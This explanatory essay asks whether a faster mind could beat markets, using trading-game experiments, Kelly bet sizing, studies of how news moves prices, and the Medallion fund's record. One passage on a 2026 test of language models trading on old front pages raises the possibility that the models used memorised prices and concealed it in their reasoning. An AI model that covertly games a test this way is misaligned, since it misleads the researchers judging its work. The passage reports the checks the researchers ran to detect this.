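Seeing the next day's news helped the players very little. They got the direction right in 51.5% of their 2,067 trades. Their average gain was 3.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 45% of the players lost money, and 16% lost everything.

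Knowing tomorrow's prices is worth much more than knowing tomorrow's news. Six people who later played on the firm's website replayed the game until they had learned which way each market moved each day. They then bet the maximum every time and multiplied their starting money by 70,575.

Elm Wealth also invited five veteran traders, including the head of trading at a large American bank and the founder of a large hedge fund. They were right 63% of the time and finished with an average of 2.3 times their starting money. All five made a profit. The median gain was 60%, but one trader raised the average by finishing with 5.6 times the starting money. Five people playing unsupervised on the same 15 days is a small sample, but they bet differently from the students, declining about a third of the bets and staking heavily on a few.

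Both groups did better with bonds than with shares. The veterans were right about bonds 71% of the time and about shares 56% of the time, while the students were right 56% and 48% of the time. This is probably because news of a strong economy usually raises interest rates and lowers bond prices, but its effect on share prices is mixed, since higher expected profits raise them and higher interest rates lower them. The students were right about bonds 58% of the time on days with an employment report or a Fed announcement, and half the time on other days.

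Elm Wealth concludes that Taleb was by and large right. That seems fair for someone who bets like the students, but too harsh on a competent trader. Suppose a trader makes the right call 60% of the time, which gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.2 per trade. Each year has about 20 days with an employment report or a scheduled Fed decision. With two independent trades on each of those days, the chance of finishing the year ahead is

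Φ(0.2 × √40) ≈ 90%

A trader who was also right 60% of the time on ordinary days would almost never have a losing year. But the game lasts only fifteen days, which is too short for a small advantage to become clear. It is far too short for anyone who bets 50 times their money, because a 2% move in the wrong direction would make them lose all of it.

### How large a bet should be

A trader who gains 50% one day and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero but only 75% of the original money. Losses do more damage than equal gains repair, and the damage grows with the square of the bet. If a trader's daily returns have mean m and standard deviation s, the money compounds at a daily rate of roughly

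m − s²/2

Let μ be the mean return of an unleveraged bet, σ its standard deviation and f the size of the bet as a multiple of the trader's capital. The growth rate is then fμ − f²σ²/2, which is highest when

f = μ / σ² = S / σ

where S is the Sharpe ratio for one day. This is Kelly's rule again, in a form that suits shares and bonds better than the version for yes-or-no contracts. Elm Wealth works through a case in which a player expects to be right 55% of the time, so that S is about 0.1. With daily standard deviations of 1.75% for shares and 1.25% for bonds, Kelly's rule recommends bets of about 6 times capital on shares and 8 times on bonds.

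At that size the money grows by S²/2 a day. A trader who bets twice as much has no long-run growth, and one who bets even more loses money in the long run, even though each bet is favourable on average.

Most people find Kelly bets uncomfortably large. The Merton share, named after the economist Robert Merton, adjusts for this by dividing the Kelly bet by a number γ that measures the investor's aversion to risk:

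f = S / (γσ)

Kelly's rule is the case where γ is 1. Elm Wealth puts γ between 2 and 4 for a typical wealthy investor, who should therefore bet between a half and a quarter of the Kelly amount.

The students mostly bet far more. On about 30% of the days they traded, they bet a total of more than 20 times their money, and they did not bet more on the days when they were more often right. If they had made the same guesses but always bet 6 times their money on shares and 8 times on bonds, they would have gained an average of 10%. Nobody would have gone bust, and only 4% would have lost more than half their money, compared with 28% in the real game.

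A faster mind could apply these formulas instantly, but it would need to know its own Sharpe ratio, which it could estimate only from a record of its past predictions.

### Language models with the same newspapers

In June 2026 Elm Wealth repeated the game with language models, as Bell, Haghani and White (2026) report in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* Each model read the text of the same 15 front pages and started with an imaginary $1 million. The researchers told each model to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American investor whose entire financial wealth was at stake.

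They tested four models in their ordinary form, then three in versions that reason longer before answering. Finally, they had the models read the firm's book on bet sizing before playing.

| Model | Hit rate | Sharpe ratio per day | Mean daily return | Standard deviation | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary versions** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 0.31 | 10.5% | 33.3% | $2.59 million |
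| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 0.21 | 3.9% | 19.4% | $1.47 million |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | 0.12 | 4.5% | 34.8% | $0.97 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 0.02 | 1.0% | 38.5% | $0.49 million |
| **High reasoning** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 0.50 | 9.8% | 19.5% | $3.34 million |
| GPT-5, high effort | 62.6% | 0.34 | 9.2% | 27.0% | $2.76 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 0.16 | 8.3% | 53.3% | $0.53 million |
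| **After reading the book** | | | | | |
| Claude | 65.3% | 0.47 | 2.2% | 4.8% | $1.37 million |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 0.32 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $1.20 million |
| Gemini | 57.9% | 0.22 | 2.2% | 9.9% | $1.30 million |
| Grok | 46.8% | 0.14 | 0.9% | 6.3% | $1.12 million |

GPT-5 provides the closest test of how much extra thinking helps, because the researchers ran the same model at two levels of effort. More reasoning raised its hit rate from 54.3% to 62.6% and its daily Sharpe ratio from 0.21 to 0.34. The best achievable growth rate, reached at the Kelly bet, is half the square of the Sharpe ratio, so it rose from about 2.2% to 5.8% a day. Claude improved too, but the researchers also switched to a different and generally stronger model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from thinking longer.

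This is encouraging for the faster mind, but the evidence is thin. Fifteen days and two markets allowed only 30 calls, and GPT-5 improved by getting two or three more of them right. The models played the same 15 days repeatedly (ten rounds each in the basic test), which averages out the randomness in a model's answers but adds no new days. With different days, the gap might have been much larger or might have vanished.

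Memory could also have helped, since all 15 days fall within the period the models' training data covers, and language models can recall some past market prices. The researchers gave the models no price data and checked their written reasoning, except Grok's, for signs of cheating, but a model could still lean towards the right answer without mentioning why.

The day-by-day bets suggest that it did not do so consistently. On two of the 15 days, all four ordinary models bet on average that shares would rise and bonds would fall, and they were wrong about both markets. This also suggests that consulting several models is less useful than it may seem, because they may make the same mistakes when interpreting the same news.

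Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a trader can forecast fairly well and still lose money. It was right 55.3% of the time and gained an average of 8.3% a day, but its daily standard deviation was 53.3%. By the growth formula, its money compounded at about

0.083 − 0.533² / 2 = −0.059

or −6% a day, which leaves about 40% of the starting money after 15 days. It actually finished with 53%. Kelly's rule would have set its daily standard deviation equal to its Sharpe ratio, at about 16%. With bets less than a third as large, the same forecasts would have earned roughly 1.2% a day, or 20% over the game.

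The smaller models made the same mistake. On the first day in the researchers' list, Grok's average bet was 15 times its money against shares and 15 times in favour of bonds. Shares rose 2.70% and bonds fell 0.81%, so bets of that size would have lost 53% of its money in one day. All four models explained Kelly's approach correctly when Bell and colleagues asked them to bet on a biased coin, but they didn't apply it to shares and bonds until they were given a book about it. The book made little difference to their hit rates, but every model then finished with a profit.

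Song and Jain (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?*, reach a more general version of this result in a mathematical model of an economy with ordinary investors and AI investors who predict the future more accurately. Depending on how the market is set up, the AI investors may still die out, meaning that their share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. The model shows only that this can happen and gives little indication of how likely it is. Plausible causes include betting too much and spending a larger share of their wealth each year than rivals do.

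### Stolen press releases

Some of the students' difficulty came from having front-page news, which covers the whole world, rather than company results, which mainly affect one share price. Elm Wealth acknowledges that players might have done much better with company news and the chance to trade individual shares.

Between 2010 and 2015, hackers stole corporate press releases from the companies that distribute them, and traders used the releases to buy and sell shares before publication. The group made more than $100 million, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019), and several of its trades earned over $1 million within two days.

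In *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, Xie (2020) studied more than 1,000 announcements that sophisticated traders traded on using stolen documents. The traders could choose among many documents, and they favoured shares that were easy to trade and whose prices then moved a lot. Even so, Xie found that they were often wrong about individual announcements, though they made large profits overall.

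Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022) report in *Price revelation from insider trading* that the hackers used the wording of the releases as well as the figures, and were more likely to trade when both pointed the same way, a further sign of how difficult the choice was. The hackers' orders also gave away some of the news. Market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and share prices reacted about 15% less when the results came out because they had already moved part of the way.

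The figures alone can mislead because a results announcement contains much more than last quarter's profit. *Warp speed price moves* (2026) finds that share prices often jump after an announcement even when reported earnings match expectations. Investors may be reacting to the company's forecast for next year, or to something worrying in its sales. A mind that could compare the whole document with everything the company had published before would probably have had a higher hit rate than the hackers.

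### What a headline leaves out

A front page reports what happened, but rarely how much of it traders had already expected, and only the unexpected part moves prices. Several of Elm Wealth's players complained that they didn't know what traders had been worrying about at the time.

Language models have the same problem. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting next-day share returns from Dow Jones headlines published between 2004 and 2025. One used a language model's numerical representation of each headline. The other sorted headlines into categories, such as analyst downgrades, and predicted the average return that had followed earlier headlines in the same category. The category averages did better. When headlines about earnings were rewritten, the language-model forecasts changed a lot depending on whether earnings had risen or fallen, but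 much less depending on the actual figures. The paper concludes that describing news more fully is different from measuring how surprising it is.

To measure how much a piece of news will surprise the market, a trader would need to know the analysts' forecasts, the company's earlier hints, the prices of related securities and the rumours, all as they stood the day before. That takes a lot of reading, which creates an opportunity for a mind with time to do all of it.

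The right response also depends on the kind of news. Kargarzadeh (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, used a language model to label 4.57 million articles about American companies from 2023 to 2026. After news with hard numbers, such as earnings or dividends, prices kept moving in the same direction for weeks. After softer stories, such as a product launch or a change of leadership, prices reversed their initial move. A trader who read both kinds correctly and held both positions for a month would have profited from the hard news but lost much of the initial gain on the softer stories.

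### How much of a price movement the news explains

Even a perfect reader of the news can explain only part of the movement in prices. Economists measure this part with R², the share of the variance in returns that a given set of facts explains. It ranges from 0, when the facts explain none of the variance, to 1, when they explain all of it.

In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) estimated how much of the American stock market's movement could be explained by economic news. They used statistical models to isolate the unexpected part of monthly figures on dividends, industrial production, interest rates, inflation and other economic conditions. These surprises explained about a fifth of the variance in monthly returns between 1926 and 1985. More generous methods raised the figure to about a third.

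They then looked at 49 major political and military events between 1941 and 1987. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. It fell 4.37% after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but rose slightly on news of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The researchers chose events that the New York Times thought had affected investors, so these figures probably overstate the effect of world news.

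"What Moves Stock Prices?" also worked backwards from price moves to news, listing the 50 largest daily moves since 1946 with the New York Times's explanations. Some explanations were convincing, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, after which shares fell 6.62%. For a fall of 6.73% in September 1946, the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". For the crash of October 1987, when the market lost a fifth of its value in a day, it cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit, which had been public for months.

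The returns of individual companies are no easier to explain. In *R²*, Roll (1988) tried to explain the returns of large American companies using economy-wide influences and the returns of other companies in the same industry. With hindsight, he could explain about 35% of the variance in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. If company news caused the rest, excluding days with news should have improved the fit substantially, but it barely did. Roll suggested that private information or occasional trading frenzies might explain the remaining variance.

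Even with better tools for reading, the text of company news still explains only a small part of price movements. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026), in *Accounting for News*, had a language model read 466,000 reports of important events that American companies filed between 2014 and 2023. The text accounted for 5.5% of the variance in the companies' returns on the day of the filing, after removing the movement of the whole market. The researchers used only a simple linear formula to turn the model's reading into a forecast, so a more capable reader might extract more. The part of the returns that the text explained was small, but it accounted for 28% of the relationship between the day's returns and the company's sales growth over the next year.

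R² can be converted into a hit rate, which makes these studies comparable with the Crystal Ball game. If the forecast and the return both follow normal distributions, a trader who makes full use of the news gets the direction right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√R²) / π

| Share of variance that the news explains | Hit rate of a perfect reader |
|---|---|
| 5.5% (company filings) | 58% |
| 20% (surprises in economic figures) | 65% |
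| One third | 70% |
| 50% | 75% |

The veteran traders' 63% would correspond to news that explains about 16% of the variance. The comparison is rough because the traders could skip difficult days and some of the studies use monthly returns, but it suggests that the veterans were already close to the best accuracy possible from a front page. More thought can bring a trader up to the limit set by the available facts but, as with the earthquake recordings, cannot raise that limit.

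### Price jumps without news

In arguing against the faster mind, the sceptic assumes that outside events move prices. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, of the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, and his colleagues have challenged that assumption with data on individual shares.

*Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) counted a jump whenever a share moved in one minute by at least four times its typical one-minute move over the preceding two hours. For about 160 American companies, it found seven or eight jumps per share per day, but only one news item every three days. Most jumps therefore could not have come from company news. Most news did not cause a jump either. In the two minutes after a news item, a jump was only about twice as likely as usual.

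One proposed explanation for large price moves is that the market is thinner than it looks. The standing offers to buy or sell a company's shares at any moment amount to between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its value. Market makers fear trading at outdated prices, so they withdraw their offers at the first sign of trouble. If a chance run of orders makes enough of them withdraw, the next ordinary order can move the price sharply.

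Later studies have repeated the finding. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, used 300 American shares and five years of Bloomberg news. After removing market-wide events, they found that only 1,073 of 106,680 groups of jumps, or 1%, occurred close in time to a news item about the company. Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Riding Wavelets*, argue that when several shares jump within the same minute, the jump has often spread from one share to another. Working outside this group, Aït-Sahalia, Li and Li (2024), in *So Many Jumps, So Few News*, find that most relevant news quickly leads to a jump, but that the vast majority of jumps have no identifiable public news behind them.

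These counts understate the importance of news. Most of the jumps are small, and a trader who foresaw one would often earn less than the cost of trading. Marcaccioli and colleagues also studied only regular trading hours, but companies publish most of their important news when the exchange is closed.

For large movements of whole markets, the evidence points the other way. Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, had trained readers classify newspaper accounts of more than 8,000 large daily moves in 19 countries. In the United States and Britain, the share of moves without an explanation fell from about 35% to 10% over 90 years. But a journalist who has to write about a 3% fall will usually find something to blame. Baker and colleagues say they did not examine whether the size of the moves matched the news. The economist Bradford Cornell, who updated the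 work of Cutler and colleagues in 2013, thought the mystery had deepened because the unexplained moves had become larger, according to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*

In the Bundesbank paper *What Moves Markets?* (2022), Kerssenfischer and Schmeling measured, without relying on journalists, how much of the movement in American and European share and bond prices since 2002 took place in short periods around known news. They found that about half did, well above the older estimates. They acknowledge that news might work indirectly, by setting off trades that have little to do with what a company or bond is worth.

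The breakdown of that half matters more for the faster mind than the total. According to SUERF's *What Moves Markets?* (2023), unscheduled events account for only 11% to 16% of price movements. The rest of that half comes from regular releases, such as employment reports, whose dates everybody knows. St. Louis Fed's *What Causes "Jumps" in Stock Prices?* (2025) counts 638 jumps in the Dow Jones index between 2007 and 2020, of which 221 came within half an hour of an important economic announcement. The Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions were behind 140 of them. Most of the other jumps had no obvious cause, though the researchers did not check systematically for political or military news.

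So wars and earthquakes are probably a weaker objection to the faster mind than they first appear. They can ruin a trader who has bet on calm, as Leeson had, but they cause only a small part of daily price movements. A larger part seems to come from the market itself. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) argues that traders should therefore study the market's internal state, including how much others have borrowed, which positions they share and how many standing offers remain.

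Some of this is visible to anyone who can process it. Marcaccioli and colleagues found that jumps caused by news come suddenly, while other jumps tend to follow a gradual rise in volatility and a price trend. A faster mind might notice this build-up across thousands of shares at once. But the most useful facts, such as who has borrowed how much and at what price they would be forced to sell, are private.

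Rising volatility also predicts the size of the next move better than its direction. A trader who expected a large move either way could buy the pairs of options that Leeson sold, which pay more the further the price moves. That would be profitable only if the sellers had missed the same signs and set their premiums too low.

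## The Medallion fund and August 2007: many small bets and the days they fail together

News explains only part of each price movement, so even a trader who interprets it superbly will often be wrong. Such a trader can still make money by placing many small bets, as the Medallion fund has done for more than thirty years. The fund belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm near New York that the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. Its record is the strongest evidence that people with machines can beat the market year after year. Nothing outsiders have learned suggests that it forecasts wars or earthquakes.

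### Thirty-one years without a loss

Medallion started trading in 1988 with $20 million. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the public learned the fund's results from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, which lists its size and trading profit for every year up to 2018. Returns averaged 66% a year before fees and 39% after. The gap is wide because the fund eventually charged 5% of the money invested each year plus 44% of the profits, according to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*.

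Medallion had no losing years before fees. Its worst year was 1989, when it made nothing before fees and its investors lost 4.1% after fees. Its best years came when other investors panicked. Before fees, it returned 128% in 2000, when technology shares collapsed, and 137% in 2007 and 152% in 2008, during the financial crisis. A plausible reason is that frightened investors rush to sell and accept low prices, which benefits whoever buys from them.

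The finance professor Bradford Cornell asked in a paper whether Medallion was the ultimate counterexample to efficient markets. He calculated that $100 invested in the fund in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, according to *Renaissance*, a blog post by The 7 Circles. He also found that the fund's returns tended to move against the market's, so they can't be a reward for ordinary market risk.

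Nobody earned that $398.7 million. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, point out that $20 million compounding at 63% a year would have become $78 trillion, while the fund's profits over the 31 years came to a little over $100 billion. From 2002, Renaissance kept the fund at a roughly constant size and paid out the gains. If the payouts earned nothing afterwards, the original $20 million grew by 31.8% a year. That assumption is harsh, since the owners presumably invested their payouts. The 66% fairly measures how well the fund traded, while the 31.8% is closer to what a trader earns with more money than it can invest profitably.

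The yearly returns before fees had a standard deviation of about 32%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of about 2. A trader with that ratio should lose money in roughly one year out of 44, so 31 years without a loss is not surprising. The ratio slightly understates the fund's dependability because unusually good years count as risk.

These figures are hard to verify. *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent* (Bawa, 2026) cites a regulatory filing showing that no independent firm values any of Medallion's assets, whereas an independent administrator values 99% of the assets in the Renaissance funds that accept outside money. There are also small inconsistencies. Bloomberg gives Medallion's 2007 gain as 85.9%, but Zuckerman's profit figure and the usual fees imply about 74%. Still, the record is unlikely to be largely imaginary, because the firm pays out profits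 every six months and Simons had an estimated $23.5 billion in 2020 (Forbes, cited by Guo and Liu).

### What outsiders know about its methods

Simons, a former code breaker, began by trading commodities on his own judgment of supply and demand. He found this gut-wrenching and turned to other mathematicians to help him look for statistical patterns. Medallion had switched entirely to short-term trading by 1990, when it made 56% after fees.

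In 1993 the firm recruited Robert Mercer and Peter Brown from IBM, where their group had taught computers to translate French by finding matches in the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, instead of programming the rules of grammar. At Renaissance they looked for patterns in prices in a similar way. Brown once gave the example that French shares are slightly less likely to rise when it is cloudy in Paris. The effect was too weak to earn much, but Brown argued that any strong, sensible signal "would have long ago been traded out", so the firm collected large numbers of weak ones.

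By 2016, according to Bloomberg, Medallion ran dozens of strategies as one system. It held positions for seconds to months and made most of its profit from shares, using leverage of four to five times its capital. Its researchers spent heavily on cleaning data and studied how their own orders moved prices, which other firms consider a particularly hard problem. Rivals told Bloomberg that Renaissance ran faster than everyone else, by which they seem to have meant the pace of its research more than the speed of its orders. Even so, Mercer and Brown needed four years to get the share-trading system to work.

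### Why a 50.75% hit rate can be enough

Zuckerman reports that Mercer told a friend the firm was right 50.75% of the time. To see how anyone could get rich that way, suppose a trader gains £1 with probability p on each bet and otherwise loses £1. The average gain is 2p − 1, and the standard deviation is very close to £1 when p is near one half. After N independent bets, the average total is N(2p − 1) and the standard deviation is √N. Dividing one by the other gives the Sharpe ratio for the period in which the trader places the bets:

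(2p − 1)√N

A trader who wins 50.75% of even-money £1 bets makes an average of 1.5 pence per bet, with a typical swing of £1. With 100 bets a year, the ratio of average yearly profit to its typical swing is 0.15, and nobody could distinguish the trader from someone tossing a coin. With 10,000 bets the ratio is 1.5, enough to make money in about 14 years out of 15.

The same formula gives the amount of history a trader needs before trusting a weak signal. If the signal is right 50.75% of the time, the ratio reaches the usual threshold of 2 after about 17,800 independent observations. A signal that applies to thousands of shares every day might supply them within months, but one with a single observation per trading day, like the clouds over Paris, would take about 70 years.

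Thinking faster doesn't shorten those 70 years. A fast researcher can also test far more ideas, but out of 10,000 worthless signals, about 230 will pass the threshold by luck. Testing more ideas therefore requires a stricter threshold, which requires more history. Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 increases the number of observations needed to about 111,000. A faster mind would still find the useful signals in the existing records much sooner than Mercer and Brown did, but it would have to discard many false ones.

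### A ceiling on the number of useful bets

Bets on different shares are never fully independent, because one shock can move many shares at once. Correlation does to a trader's bets what it did to a shop's customers, whose decisions stopped cancelling out when something influenced all of them. If ρ is the correlation between any two bets, the standard deviation of the total becomes √(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ]), and the Sharpe ratio becomes

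(2p − 1) √(N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

As N grows, this approaches a limit:

(2p − 1) / √ρ

The table shows the Sharpe ratio at a hit rate of 50.75%.

| Bets a year | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.00001 | ρ = 0.0001 | ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.43 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 4.5 | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.47 |

A correlation of 0.0001 means that shared shocks cause only a hundredth of one per cent of the variation in each bet's result. That is too small to notice by comparing two bets, yet it keeps the ratio from rising above 1.5, and going from 100,000 bets to a million barely raises it.

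Medallion itself may be near such a ceiling. Bloomberg wrote in 2007 that the fund turned over its holdings dozens of times a year. If it held 3,000 positions and replaced each of them 50 times a year, it would place 150,000 bets. At 50.75%, fully independent bets would give a ratio of 5.8, not 2. A correlation of 0.00005 between bets would explain the difference. This is a rough estimate using invented position numbers, and trading costs or unequal bets could also explain some of the gap.

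Once a faster mind has placed enough bets of one kind, placing more is close to useless. It can raise the ceiling by forecasting better, since improving its hit rate from 50.75% to 51.5% doubles the ceiling. It can also look for bets that depend on different things. If it finds four groups of bets, each with a ceiling of 1.5, and no shock affects more than one group, the combined ceiling is 1.5 × √4, or 3. Finding such groups requires studying regional electricity prices, freight contracts and the bonds of obscure companies, and human funds have a limited number of people to assign. This work takes a lot of thought, so it looks like one of the better uses of speed.

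The formula's weakness is that it treats ρ as a constant. Suppose a trader places 1,000 bets a day at 50.75% and earns an average of £15 a day with a standard deviation of £32. The bets are uncorrelated on ordinary days but have a correlation of 0.1 on one bad day. The standard deviation that day is about £318, ten times the usual, and a one-standard-deviation swing in the wrong direction wipes out about a month of profits. The trader could not detect this risk from a record of ordinary days.

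### Three days in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, thousands of bets failed together. Market-neutral funds suffered most. They bought some shares and bet against others of equal value, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have made little difference to them. Yet they lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, while American shares rose. By the following week, the press was reporting that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% for the month. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

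The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. It buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The amount it puts into share i is

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return and N is the number of shares. A minus sign in front of the amount means a bet against the share. The strategy makes money when yesterday's movements partly reverse. They often do, because a large seller pushes a price down for a while, and whoever buys from that seller earns a small reward.

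By 2006 the strategy needed positions worth about eight times a fund's capital to earn as much as it had in 1998 with positions worth twice the capital. Khandani and Lo therefore simulated both levels.

| August 2007 | Positions twice the capital | Positions eight times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
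| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Without the extra leverage, the strategy lost 6.85% in three days. Judged by the previous year's returns, this was a loss of 7.6 standard deviations and should never have happened. With positions worth eight times its capital, a fund that sold everything on Thursday evening was down about 24% for the week, while one that held through Friday was down between 5% and 6%.

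Khandani and Lo think that a large fund or a bank's trading desk, possibly short of cash after losses on mortgages, sold a portfolio of shares in a hurry. Other funds had searched the same historical data for patterns, so they held many of the same positions. The sale pushed down the prices of shares they owned and pushed up the prices of those they had bet against. Some funds then cut their positions, either from caution or because their lenders insisted, which caused the next day's losses. Friday's rebound is the best evidence for the theory, because prices would probably not have recovered in one day if the patterns had stopped working.

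In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to find when the selling began. They place a short burst between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one between the opening and 1 p.m. on Monday the 6th. They also found signs that market makers withdrew from the 8th onwards, when the funds most needed someone to trade with. Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's books, and they call their explanation speculative and tentative.

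Medallion lost almost $1 billion in a few days, about a fifth of the fund, according to Bloomberg. Renaissance's executives were about to sell positions to save the rest when the market turned. The fund then recovered the entire loss and had one of its best years. Bloomberg reports that the executives learned not to interfere with their models. That is a dangerous lesson to draw from one episode, because holding on might have ruined the fund if the forced seller had owned enough shares to keep selling for another week.

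By Monday lunchtime, prices showed unusual losses in the positions that quantitative funds favoured, while most of the market was calm. A faster mind, with years of subjective time to compare thousands of shares, might well have concluded that somebody was liquidating a portfolio. But whether to buy on Tuesday or wait until Thursday evening depended on how much the seller had left to sell, and the mind couldn't have worked out that amount, which was known to the seller and perhaps its lenders.

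Long-Term Capital Management had gone through something similar in 1998. Its partners included Robert Merton, whose rule for sizing bets came up in the Crystal Ball game. The fund bet that small gaps between the prices of related bonds would close, and it seemed to be protected against market-wide movements. When Russia defaulted on its debt on 17 August, investors everywhere rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened instead. As prices fell, lenders demanded cash, which forced sales at still lower prices. The fund lost 44% of its investors' money in August and almost $4 billion in all, according to *An Introduction to Hedge Funds* (2009). Khandani and Lo tested their share strategy on the same weeks and found little or no effect. By 2007, such strategies held far more money and used more leverage, and trouble could spread to them from a market unrelated to shares.

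Rules can change suddenly, too. In 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission temporarily banned bets against the shares of some financial companies, and the list eventually grew to 799 securities. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on kinds of uncertainty in finance, uses the ban as an example of a risk that data may not help anyone measure. A market-neutral fund needs to bet against shares as much as it needs to buy them, and no study of past prices would have shown that the ban was coming.

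### October 2026

Crowded positions caused losses again in October 2026, as they had in August 2007. The market-neutral funds in an index from the research firm PivotalPath lost 2.48% that month, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%, according to preliminary figures in Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. It was the index's worst October on record, and the loss was among the worst tenth of monthly results in the past ten years. Investors had begun to doubt the value of AI companies, and funds that had bought the same AI shares were selling them together.

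Data from Goldman Sachs suggest that different kinds of fund had come to own much the same investments. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, stock pickers, computer-driven funds and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week as AI Trades* (2026) reports three such days in 2026 by 19 October, the latest on 15 October. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reports that quantitative funds in China lost their gains for the year.

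But the losses were far from universal. Two Renaissance funds that take outside money gained 6% and 4.6% that month, while many other quantitative funds lost about 1%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Evidently some bets did not depend on AI shares. Outsiders can't tell whether Renaissance had looked for such bets on purpose or had a lucky month. In November several large multi-strategy firms made money again, even though investors were still leaving AI shares. Point72 gained 2.4% and Millennium 0.9%, according to Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*.

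The selloff in October 2026 was slower than the one in August 2007 and probably harder to interpret. In 2007 there had been no bad news about the companies whose shares fell, which was a good reason to expect a rebound. In 2026 funds were selling because others were selling, but investors had also changed their minds about what AI companies were worth, so anyone waiting for prices to return to normal would have needed to know what the normal prices were.

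### How much money the bets can absorb

A strategy's capacity is limited because buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down, which traders call market impact. A rule of thumb that fits large orders in many markets is that the impact grows with the square root of the order's size:

impact ≈ σ √(Q / V)

Here Q is the value of the order, V is the value of all trading in that share in a day and σ is the share's daily standard deviation. Suppose investors trade $100 million of a share each day and σ is 2%. An order for $1 million then costs about 0.2% in impact. An order four times as large costs 0.4%, and since the trader pays that on four times as much stock, the total cost is eight times as high.

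If the trader expects a gain of α and pays the full impact, the profit is

Q [α − σ √(Q / V)]

which is largest when

Q = V (2α / 3σ)²

At that size, impact takes two thirds of the expected gain, leaving the trader one third. For a forecast gain of 0.1%, the best order in this example is about $111,000, and the profit is $37. For a forecast gain of 0.5%, the best order is $2.8 million and the profit is about $4,600, or 125 times as much. Profit grows with the cube of the forecast gain because a trader with a better forecast can earn more on each dollar and invest more dollars.

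Rivals' trades reduce α as they reach the same conclusion, so a faster mind that reached it first could trade at a larger α, and even a modest lead could be worth a lot. But each additional conclusion with an α of only 0.1% would earn just $37.

Simons decided almost from the beginning that too much money would destroy Medallion's returns. The fund held about $5.2 billion from 2002 to 2009 and about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. Between those periods, its average return before fees fell from 81% to 72%, while its average yearly profit rose from $4.2 billion to $7.1 billion. The panics of 2007 and 2008 raised the earlier returns, so the comparison overstates how much the larger size reduced them. Doubling the fund apparently did little harm, but Renaissance chose not to double it again.

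The filing of July 2026 lists $61 billion of assets, a gross figure that includes assets bought with borrowed money. With the leverage that Bloomberg described, it would correspond to between $12 billion and $15 billion of the owners' money. Bawa reads the filing as a sign that Medallion has far outgrown $10 billion, but this estimate would mean growth of 20% to 50%, rather than a sixfold increase.

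Medallion, the most successful trading operation on record, had its best year in dollars in 2013, when it made $8.9 billion. That is more than the estimated prize for winning every stock-market race in the world for a year, but less than 0.02% of the $51 trillion that American shares were worth at the end of 2020.

To manage larger sums, Renaissance opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund to outsiders in 2005. Simons said the fund could in theory handle $100 billion. It holds positions for months or longer and aims to beat the S&P 500 by four to six percentage points a year before fees, according to Institutional Investor's *James Simons*. The fund lost money in 2007, 2008 and 2009, while Medallion earned 137%, 152% and 75% before fees. Celarier (2020), in *Does Jim Simons Have the Zuckerman Curse?*, reported that in October 2020 the Institutional Equities fund was heading for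 another losing year. Cornell called the results of the outside funds "relatively mundane and in no way comparable to Medallion", according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*.

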